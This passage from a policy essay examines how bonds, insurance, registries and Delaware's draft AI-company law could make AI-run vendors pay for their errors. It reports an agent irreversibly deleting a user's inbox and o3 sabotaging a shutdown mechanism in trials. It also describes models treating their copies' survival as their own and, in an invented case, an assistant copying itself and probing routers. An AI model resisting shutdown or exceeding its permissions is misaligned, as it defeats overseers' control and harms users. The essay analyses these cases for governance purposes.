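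Firms that left the industry abandoned 65% fewer wells per lease they had operated. Violations of two water-protection rules fell by about 24%. Well blowouts, which are uncontrolled releases of oil or gas, fell by 69% relative to the number of drilling rigs, or by 51% when Louisiana is used as a comparison. The evidence on blowouts is weaker than the rest because half the records did not clearly identify the operator, so Boomhower relied on statewide totals.

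Part of the improvement came from a change in who was drilling. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) explains that premiums depended on a driller's finances and safety record, and that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left the market. A flat asset requirement would have produced a worse outcome, because it would remove small firms whatever their records. Some careful small firms probably left too. By 2003 legislators were considering a bill to change the bonding law, and its supporters said it would protect small oil businesses, according to the Texas House Research Organization.

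The bonds were small compared with the harm. Under the Texas Natural Resources Code's *Section 91.1042. Blanket Bond* (2019), a producer with up to ten wells can cover them all with a $25,000 bond, and one with 99 wells needs only $50,000, or about $505 a well. Boomhower put the state's average cost of plugging and cleaning up a well at $14,300, and the total damage from an abandoned well at about $120,000, though the second figure depends on many assumptions. Encouragingly, these small bonds still had large effects. In the billing example, too, the first few tens of thousands of dollars at stake make the most difference.

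Small bonds leave most of the cost of plugging wells uncovered. In the 2015 financial year, bankrupt producers' bonds covered less than 16% of what Texas spent on plugging wells, according to the Public Interest Network's *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020), an advocacy report. The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 inactive Texas wells had no established owner in 2025 because the company was bankrupt or no longer existed.

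A bond for billing checks would be harder to run than one for plugging wells. An inspector can see whether a producer has plugged a well, but a vendor and a buyer may argue for months about who caused a billing fault. Texas could also refuse to renew a producer's licence. A company that checks billing records normally needs no licence, so the bond would depend on customers or other vendors asking for it.

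### Whether insurers will cover AI-run vendors

Errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work, would normally pay for a missed billing fault. General liability policies mostly cover injuries and property damage, and cyber policies mostly cover break-ins and leaked data. Afroze (2026) reports in *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* that the American insurer W.R. Berkley introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of policy, including errors and omissions, which removes cover for claims related to the "actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI. AIG and Great American later introduced their own exclusions.

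A law firm that uses AI for some of its research would lose part of its cover under such wording. The second subcontractor would lose almost all of it, because AI agents produce everything it sells. Its owner might keep paying for a policy that could almost never pay a claim, and a customer who asked only for proof of insurance would not notice.

*Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that AI exclusions were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies by November 2026. In an interview reported in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally says that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that most companies have not bought separate AI cover. Kenneally has a commercial interest, since her company aims to supply insurers with evidence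 for pricing AI risks, but the trade press describes the same trend.

Most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, according to a think tank's report described in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). That may help a vendor with an old policy, since courts often read unclear wording against the insurer that wrote it. But the buyer might have to wait for the vendor and its insurer to finish a lawsuit before collecting anything.

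Afroze lists AI cover from Munich Re, Beazley, Chubb and several start-ups, but describes the market as fragmented, costly and out of reach for many organisations. Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, raised $10 million in October 2026. It plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad decisions before they take effect and cover the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). If the monitoring works, Harbor would be close to the insurer Shavell describes that can observe how much care a policyholder takes. But the $10 million alone would cover only ten failures like the buyer's.

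### What an insurer can see

AI agents are arguably easier to insure than people. An insurer could run a vendor's software on a thousand old billing files with known faults and count how many of the faults it misses, whereas it cannot observe an accountant's thinking. It could also require the vendor to keep a record of every test. If insurers did this well, compulsory cover could lead the company with $40,000 to take close to full care.

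Insurers are not yet ready to price the risk of AI agents. The actuary James Li, in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, points to two obstacles. Agents leave a thin record of what they did, and they may act differently when given the same task again. Li describes how an OpenClaw agent immediately and irreversibly deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory, and how hard it was to reconstruct exactly what the agent had done and why. Repeated trials can deal with the second obstacle, since an insurer needs only the average failure rate, but they measure only the version the insurer saw. An owner could present software with a full set of checks, obtain a low premium, and switch to a cheaper version the next day. Continuous monitoring would make this harder.

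Cyber insurers' existing checks may not help much either. According to Kenneally, standard cyber controls made no difference in 92% of AI incidents. The billing example seems to fit this pattern, since good passwords would not have caught the fault.

Even an accurate failure rate would not be enough to set the premium if vendors fail together. Suppose an insurer charges $10,000 each to cover 100 careful jobs. It collects $1 million and expects one failure, which would cost it $1 million. If every vendor uses the same AI model and a flaw in it makes them all miss the same fault, the insurer owes $100 million. As an example of how widely one problem can spread, Li reports that reviewers found 341 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's marketplace, which had compromised over 9,000 installations. An insurer has to hold money against such events or pay another insurer to share the risk, so the real premium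 would be well above $10,000.

Afroze proposes a solution from shipping. In 1855, after a new British law exposed shipowners to claims that ordinary insurers did not want to cover, some shipowners formed a club whose members paid one another's claims. Twelve such clubs now cover more than 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share any claim above $10 million among themselves and buy further cover together, up to $3.1 billion for a single claim. Members must meet safety standards or risk higher fees or the loss of their cover.

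In Afroze's version, AI vendors and the companies that use them would have to join an industry pool once they passed a certain size. Victims would claim from the pool without proving fault, and the pool would then recover the money from any member whose negligence had caused the loss. This would help the buyer a great deal, but it would work less well on a thinly capitalized company, from which the pool could recover no more than $40,000. The more careful members would pay the rest. The owner could also avoid joining by splitting the business into companies below the threshold, much as New York's taxi owners divided their fleets. It would be harder for a shipowner to divide a single ship this way.

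### When the insured company disappears

Errors and omissions policies usually cover only claims made while the policy is in force. If the owner closes the company and stops paying premiums, the buyer may therefore have no insurer to claim from, even though the company was insured when it did the work. A buyer can take months to notice an error such as undercharging. The buyer would be safer if the vendor had paid in advance for an extension that allowed claims for a few years after the company closed.

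In an August 2026 essay, Pearson raises the more general problem of whether money could restrain "untethered" agents, which nobody can trace to a legally accountable person or institution. Pearson took the idea from rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, which made banks put more of their shareholders' money at risk so that they would be more cautious. For something similar to work on agents, they would need lasting identities, a reason to want money, and assets that a court could reach.

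The essay's main objection is that there is a gap between what makes a decision and what bears the penalty, which it calls the incidence problem. When a court fines an ordinary company, people inside it lose money or their jobs, which they try to avoid. An agent's decision comes from a model, code and the information available at that moment, while the money belongs to a registered company. If the same software can keep operating through another company, a court that takes all the first company's money may have no effect on the software that made the decision.

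Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect agents to protect the company that holds their resources, since the agents need those resources to keep operating. They add that big firms don't split into millions of subsidiaries because doing so would interfere with running the business. Pearson is not convinced that this would deter an agent with no business to run. Such an agent could work through many companies at once, or act without using its registered identity.

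The objection is simpler and probably stronger for the second subcontractor. Its human owner certainly wants money, but can abandon the company, just as Pearson's agent can, and leave its record of past claims behind. Insurers rely on such records when they cannot directly observe how careful a vendor is, because a vendor that expects a failure to raise its future premiums has a reason to avoid one.

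Suppose the company is fully insured and a failure would raise its later premiums by $250,000 in total. It takes as much care as any vendor with $250,000 to lose, and fails 2% of the time. If the owner can instead open a new company for $2,000 and pay a newcomer's premium, a failure costs the owner only $2,000, so the company takes no care and fails 10% of the time. An insurer that expects this will charge every new company, including the honest ones, $100,000 a job. The premium plays the same role as the dues in Friedman and Resnick's model, but here it may be too high for any new company to pay.

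Pearson notes that the usual ways to keep policyholders careful all fail if the agent's full risk profile doesn't stay attached to whatever the policy covers. For example, a deductible makes the vendor pay the first part of each loss, but a company that has closed won't pay it. The insurer can avoid this problem by collecting the deductible in advance, which amounts to a bond. It can also ask who owns the company and which companies that person has owned before. If the owner lies, the insurer has grounds to cancel the policy, but the buyer may then lose cover too, unless the law makes the insurer pay victims anyway.

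If a vendor's owner closes the company, they cannot take a bond that somebody else already holds, so the loss still falls on whoever put up the money. The amount is difficult to set because a high requirement may push vendors to countries or markets that do not impose one. Pearson similarly argues that if banks had to meet an 80% capital requirement, much of their lending would move to less regulated firms.

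A bond also compensates the buyer, even if it doesn't make anyone more careful. Pearson compares this to maritime law, which lets a court seize and sell a ship when its owner is insolvent, out of reach or unknown. A subcontractor that rents its computing has nothing comparable to seize, so the money would have to be set aside before the work began. With a $250,000 bond and nothing else to collect, the buyer would still bear $750,000 of its $1 million loss.

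## Registering AI-run companies and naming a responsible person

Insurers and buyers can use a vendor's record of failures only if the record follows the owner from one company to the next. For that, they need a way to tell which company an AI agent works for and who owns that company. *How to Count AIs* proposes a registry that would show both. Delaware and Argentina have drafted laws for companies run by AI agents, but their rules on naming the people behind those companies are weaker than the registry's.

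### Which agent did it

The paper opens with an invented case set in 2030. A householder lets an AI assistant fix a slow internet connection. It makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap agents to probe nearby routers. Three months later FBI agents call, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the agents that probed the routers no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the copy of the assistant listed in the log.

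Arbel, Goldstein and Salib distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity ties each act to a person a victim could sue. "Thick" identity distinguishes one agent from another, so that a penalty reaches the software that chose the harmful act. They think the law will need both, because people often cannot predict what their agents will do, and punishing people for harm they could not have prevented does not deter such harm.

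They explain thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame for whatever Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna has no effect on Betty. The problem is worse if each twin is content so long as either of them gets what she wants, because Anna will then confess to Betty's wrongs and hand Betty her savings before a court can take them. Sister companies that run the same software for the same owner are like this second pair, so a penalty deters them only if it reaches all of them.

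Thin identity matters more to the buyer in the billing example, because a person owns the second subcontractor and decides whether to keep it open. An invoice would lead the buyer to the company but not necessarily to that person.

### How an A-corp would work

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI agents run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. Its founders would have to disclose its owners, and a change of owner would take effect only when it appeared in a public record.

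Each A-corp would have a private key, a secret code that its managing agent uses to sign whatever it does for the company. A registry would publish a matching public key so anyone could check the signature in a fraction of a second, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine. The managing agent could also give other agents limited permissions, such as to spend up to $100 or to read network settings without changing them. A bank or supplier would reject any act that went beyond an agent's permission.

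Every act carrying the certificate would count as the company's own, so the company could not disown a helper. In the billing example, the second subcontractor would sign both its bid and its report on the figures. Before accepting the bid, the first subcontractor's software could confirm that the company existed and that this agent was authorized to take on a job of this size.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib would keep limited liability for the owners, partly to encourage people to register their agents, though they would reconsider if it worked badly. They also want courts to pierce the veil more readily when owners exploit the ease of creating new companies. Unless a court pierces the veil, an A-corp with $40,000 would leave the buyer $960,000 short, as an ordinary company would.

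A court could take the money and computing that the agents depend on, so a managing agent would check the other agents' work and share its keys only with agents it had reason to trust. Companies that did this badly would run out of money, so over time the surviving companies would be those whose agents worked towards the same goals.

### Whether an agent would protect its company

The paper offers some evidence that agents respond to penalties, including an online simulation in which language models change their choices as the legal consequences change. But reacting to a penalty in a simulation is easier than protecting a company's money over months of work, and the simulation does not test what happens when the agent can move elsewhere.

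In another experiment that Arbel, Goldstein and Salib cite, Palisade Research found in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that the computer held their only copy. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib infer that some models treat their copies' survival as their own survival. If so, closing one company would only mildly penalize an agent with copies in several others. They reply that an A-corp works whether or not agents behave this way, as long as all the copies belong to the same A-corp, but nothing in their proposal guarantees that.

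A vendor that uses several companies can become careless even when all of them are registered. If the owner of the $40,000 company divides its money equally among four, each has $10,000 to lose. At that level, a vendor in the earlier model stops spending on care, so the chance of failure doubles from 5% to 10%. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib say the cost of registering and funding each new company is a deterrent. Registration costs very little, so their argument depends on requiring each company to hold a substantial minimum, so that each has at least that much to lose.

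An agent might also act without its certificate, in which case the A-corp would not legally have acted. A buyer would still have some protection, because the second subcontractor has to sign a contract to get the job and be paid, so it is liable for a bad report even if uncertified helpers did the checking. Strangers would be less protected. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, would almost certainly not have presented a certificate. Excusing the company whenever the certificate was missing would also reward agents for leaving it off, so it would be better to hold the company liable for any act that other evidence linked to its agents.

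The owner may be the greatest threat to the company's assets. In a footnote, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that an owner whose aims differ from the agents' might take out all the money as dividends and close the company. The agents cannot stop this, however carefully they protect the company's $40,000.

A registry could still make owners lose more by closing a company if buyers could see which companies they had run before. In the earlier example, a cheap restart raised the chance of failure from 2% to 4.9%, and a record that followed the owner could bring it back to about 2%. Such a record would work much like Friedman and Resnick's once-only name. But under the proposal, the certificate need not identify the owner to customers, only to investigators with a legal right to ask. To help buyers, the registry would also have to show the owner's past companies, perhaps under a permanent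 number instead of a name.

### Delaware's draft: one member and a minimum of cash

A 2 June draft of the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), a type of company managed by an AI agent. AICs would operate in a supervised 30-month trial. A state committee would approve each applicant and could exempt it from particular state rules, but not from paying damages. During the trial, AICs could deal only with companies and other organisations, because the definition of a counterparty excludes individuals.

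Each AIC would have exactly one owner, called its member. The general rules let an individual be the member, but only a Delaware organisation could apply to join the trial, so the member would usually be a company with limited liability of its own. That company could name a human representative to act for it, but the draft does not make the representative liable for the AIC's debts.

An AIC could not be the member of another AIC. This would prevent Bayern's arrangement, in which two companies own each other and no person owns either. A slightly longer version would still be possible, because an AIC could own an ordinary LLC and that LLC could be the member of a second AIC, unless the committee refused the application. One LLC could also be the member of many AICs, though it would need a separate application for each innovation it wanted to test.

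An AIC would have to be "adequately capitalized", which means, among other conditions, that its assets exceed its liabilities by more than a minimum amount and that it holds at least that amount in cash or securities it could quickly sell. The draft lets the Secretary of State set the minimum. Money in an account that the company has pledged or restricted would not count as cash, and neither would an insurance policy. A vendor could therefore pass the test without insurance, and one with little cash would fail even if it had $1 million of cover.

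The liabilities include contingent ones, which are debts that may never arise, so the test could be demanding. Suppose the minimum were $40,000 and a court valued each risk at its amount multiplied by its probability, as the appeals court did in *Xonics*. A company with ten checks outstanding, each with a 5% chance of a $1 million failure, would need more than $540,000. A careful company with a 1% failure rate would need only a little over $140,000, so the rule would reward care. But under American accounting rules, companies generally record a possible loss only when it is probable, so an AIC's accounts would likely show none of these risks. The draft lets an AIC rely on reasonable accounts when deciding how much it can pay its member.

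The member could not take money out if the company would then fail the capital test. A member that knowingly did so would have to repay the excess. These limits on withdrawals would be more useful to the buyer than a minimum that applied only on the day the company opened.

### Finding the company and reading its log

Every AIC would need a registered agent, a business in Delaware that accepts legal papers on its behalf. The agent would have to represent more than 50 other entities and keep a staffed office, so a mail-forwarding address would not qualify. A claimant who could not reach the agent could serve the papers on the Secretary of State. The member and its representative would also have to accept the authority of Delaware's courts. These rules would make it hard for an AIC to avoid being sued, though it could still run out of money.

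Before doing business with anyone, the AIC would have to give them the member's name and contact details. The first subcontractor in the billing chain would get this information, but the buyer would get it only if somebody passed it up the chain.

Under § 81-301, the AI manager would have to document every action in a signed record. A participant in the trial would have to keep its records for at least two years after leaving, which should be long enough for a buyer that discovers undercharging after several months. This record would be less reliable than an A-corp's certificates, since the same software would do the work and write the record, and outsiders would have no public key to check it with. But the manager would be the company's agent whether or not it signed, so a missing signature would not excuse the company.

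A buyer would probably need to sue before it could read the log, because the draft would exempt many of the records companies submit to the state from Delaware's freedom of information law (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). In court, the buyer would have some help in proving fault. The draft presumes that an AIC knows whatever its agent knows or can work out from its abilities and training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts. The second subcontractor therefore could not easily claim that it didn't know about a fault its software was able to find.

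### When the member has to pay

Under § 81-303, the member would not owe the AIC's debts merely because it owned the AIC. The section also bars claimants from arguing that the AIC was only the member's instrument or acted as the member's agent, unless the AIC lacked adequate capital at the time of the act. Even then, the claimant would still have to prove one of those arguments to hold the member liable.

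Even if the AIC had enough capital, the member would be liable if it used the company for fraud or a "willful" violation of law. The draft defines "willful" to include cases where someone should have known that the law prohibited that kind of conduct. The member would also be liable if it let the AIC do business that the member knew, or should have known, was outside the company's stated purpose. A careless check of billing records probably fits none of these exceptions.

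The member's duty to add capital could matter much more. Under § 81-402, the member would have to put in enough to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and under § 81-403 a creditor could enforce this duty. A $1 million judgment is a liability, so if the minimum were $40,000, the second subcontractor would need more than $1,040,000 to pass the test again, and its member would owe it about $1 million. Under a literal reading of the draft, the member would therefore have to pay the buyer in full.

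The drafters probably did not mean this, because it would leave little of limited liability. Under section 81-303, being the member is also not enough to make it liable for the company's debts "by way of contribution", so a court would have to decide which provision prevailed. Even if the buyer won, it could collect only what the member owned. If the member were an LLC with $5,000, the buyer would get $45,000 instead of $40,000. Applicants would have to prove that they were adequately capitalised themselves, which should keep out members with the fewest assets, at least at the start.

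Closing an AIC would limit what a late claimant could recover. After publishing a newspaper notice, the company could bar most remaining claims not brought to court within three years. A buyer with an unbarred claim could collect from whatever the company still held and from anything the member had received after the closure began. The same member could then apply to open another AIC. Its application would have to disclose past judgments concerning the member and its key personnel, but it is unclear whether that would include a judgment against the member's previous AIC.

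| | Ordinary Delaware LLC | A-corp | Delaware's draft AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must AI-run companies use it? | No | Eventually, for agents that deal with the public | No |
| Owner on public record | None required | The human owners | The sole member, which may be an LLC |
| Minimum cash | None | Not specified | Set by the Secretary of State |
| Record of acts | None required | A certificate that others can check | A signed log that the company keeps |
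| Owner's liability | Limited | Limited | Limited, with a disputed duty to add capital |

### Where the Delaware bill stands

A state committee studying business uses of AI proposed the legislation, according to Spotlight Delaware. Supporters say that giving AI agents a legal identity would make them easier to trace and give claimants someone to sue, as reported in TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Andrew Baker, a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the liability shield is too generous and poorly justified. For the buyer, the main weakness is probably the unspecified minimum rather than the liability shield, because claims against owners often fail under existing law too.

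Delaware could also earn fees from AICs, as its Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has pointed out. Corporate taxes and fees already provide more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. The official who would set the minimum therefore has a reason to keep it low enough to attract companies.

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer. He asked for documents on safety assessments and on industry's part in the proposal, and warned that his inquiry could lead to a federal law restricting what states do on AI. Sprunt (2026) reports in *House Democrat warns 13 Trump allies to save their records* that Robert Garcia, a Democrat, is the committee's incoming chair and is preparing investigations of his own. It is unclear whether he will continue Comer's inquiry.

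Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly as of 19 November. TechSpot expected it to be introduced next year. To pass, the bill would need votes from three-fifths of the members of each house, and legislators could still change any of these provisions.

### Argentina's bill and bans on AI personhood

Argentina's government sent its own bill to Congress on 29 May 2026 to create "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents. Each company would declare in its charter that it was automated, include "Automatizada" in its name, and be liable with its assets for harm its agents caused.

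Arbel, Goldstein and Salib object in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that the bill has no registry of agents, no digital keys and no disclosure of the real owners. A victim might therefore be unable to tell which company's agents caused the harm. The objection is strong where agents injure strangers but weaker in a chain of vendors, where each company usually knows whom it hired. Even then, the buyer would still have trouble finding the vendor's real owner.

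The Argentine bill also keeps a human promoter, the person who sets up the company, liable without limit at formation. Delaware's draft has no equivalent provision. If the promoter's liability ends once the company exists, it will not help a buyer whose records go wrong a year later. To reach the owner of a disposable company, the liability would have to last for as long as the company took on work.

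Some American states have moved in the other direction by denying AI legal personhood. Idaho's 2022 law also denies it to animals and parts of the environment, and North Dakota and Utah later passed laws denying it to AI. These laws make it harder for a company to argue, as Air Canada did, that its software is responsible for itself. They would not stop an A-corp or an AIC, because in both the company is the legal person.

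A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further and forbid AI from serving as a company's director, officer or manager. An owner could comply by becoming the manager on paper and approving whatever the software decided. That would at least put a human name on the company's documents, but it would add nothing to the $40,000.

### Who has to name a company's real owners

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, a federal law, required many companies to name anyone who controlled them or owned at least 25% of them. The Treasury exempted American companies in 2025. Foreign companies must still report if they register to do business in a state, but they need not name American owners.

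The state filings reveal very little. *How to Count AIs* notes that Delaware's certificate for a new LLC requires only the company's name, an address and a registered agent, and that Wyoming requires much the same. The second subcontractor could therefore be an American company whose owner appears in no government record of ownership.

The exemption has limited effect on the buyer because the federal database was never open to the public. Its main users were law enforcement agencies and, with the company's permission, banks. Britain publishes the names of people who own more than 25% of a company or otherwise control it, and anyone can search them for free. A vendor's software could check such a register before each hire. The EU had required similar public access, but its highest court struck that rule down in 2022 on privacy grounds.

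Delaware's draft would not fill the gap. An AIC's certificate of formation would name the member, but § 81-201 would limit the certificate to a short list of items that does not include the member's own owners. If the member were an LLC, the public record would not show who owned it. Applicants to the trial would have to provide information about the member's key personnel on the application form, but the state would keep it confidential.

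### Paid stand-ins and offshore companies

Even a public register can name the wrong person. The real owner might pay somebody else to appear as the owner, which is why Hoel and Aguirre want the named person to be a human who is really in control. Making registered owners liable without limit would raise the price of hiring a stand-in, but mostly for stand-ins who have money. At a 5% chance of failure, someone with $960,000 would lose an average of $48,000 a job by standing in for the owner of the second subcontractor, while someone with $10,000 would lose $500. The real owner would choose the poorer stand-in, and the buyer would collect $50,000 if the job failed.

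Heavier penalties for false filings would deter some stand-ins. Under the Delaware draft, the signer of a filing would affirm its accuracy under penalty of perjury, and anyone who relied on information the signer knew was false could recover damages. But a filing that names a stand-in as the member is accurate if the stand-in really is the member. A better rule would require filings to name who receives the profits and who can change the software's instructions. Requiring regular proof of the member's assets would also exclude stand-ins who have nothing to lose.

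Owners who dislike these rules could register abroad. LoPucki worried that AI-run companies would move to whichever country regulated them least. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib reply that such companies still need customers and computing power, so a large country could make access to both depend on registration. In time, countries might recognise one another's A-corps if their registries met a common standard. Until then, a foreign vendor that sells online to American businesses may never need to register with a state, and so may never have to report its owners under the Treasury's rule.

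An offshore company would struggle most in the kind of work this buyer needs. The first vendor can refuse to hire subcontractors from countries that keep company owners secret. If it lets an automated auction choose, somebody has to instruct the software to exclude those countries, since the cheapest bid may come from one of them.

### Refusing to serve unregistered agents

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib expect many businesses, but not enough, to prefer registered agents. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with the agent driving it, registered or not. Some agents will present false credentials, and some customers want anonymity. Other customers will prefer not to check whether an agent is registered, because checking costs money and they can later say they didn't know.

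They would therefore eventually require agents that deal with the public to register and businesses to check those agents' credentials, much as banks must identify their customers. A business that skipped the check might become jointly liable for any harm the agent caused, and unregistered agents might lose access to banking. A narrower version would cover only high-risk fields, such as finance and healthcare.

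Banks already do much of this work, although they check the company and its owner, not whether software makes the decisions. Computing providers have more influence in theory, because an agent cannot run without computing. But refusing service would have less effect on owners who run free models on their own machines. Providers would also struggle to tell which customers were agents, since an owner can open an account in the name of an ordinary LLC and let the software use it.

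Doing so would remain lawful under Delaware's draft, which would not require an AI-run company to become an AIC. An ordinary LLC already limits its owner's liability, and it doesn't have to hold a minimum amount of cash, keep a log or add capital. An AIC would offer clearer legal authority for software to manage a company, and perhaps exemption from some licensing rules. Those advantages might attract an established business, but the owner of a disposable vendor would have little reason to apply.

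Marketplaces could enforce registration more easily, since a hub that runs automated auctions can reject any bid without credentials at almost no cost. If the law made the hub pay whatever an unregistered vendor could not, the hub would lose an average of $48,000 on each job that went to a company like the second subcontractor, so it would have good reason to reject bids from unregistered vendors. But the same company could register, keep its $40,000 and bid again the next day. To protect the buyer, the hub would also have to compare each bidder's money and insurance with the loss the job could cause.
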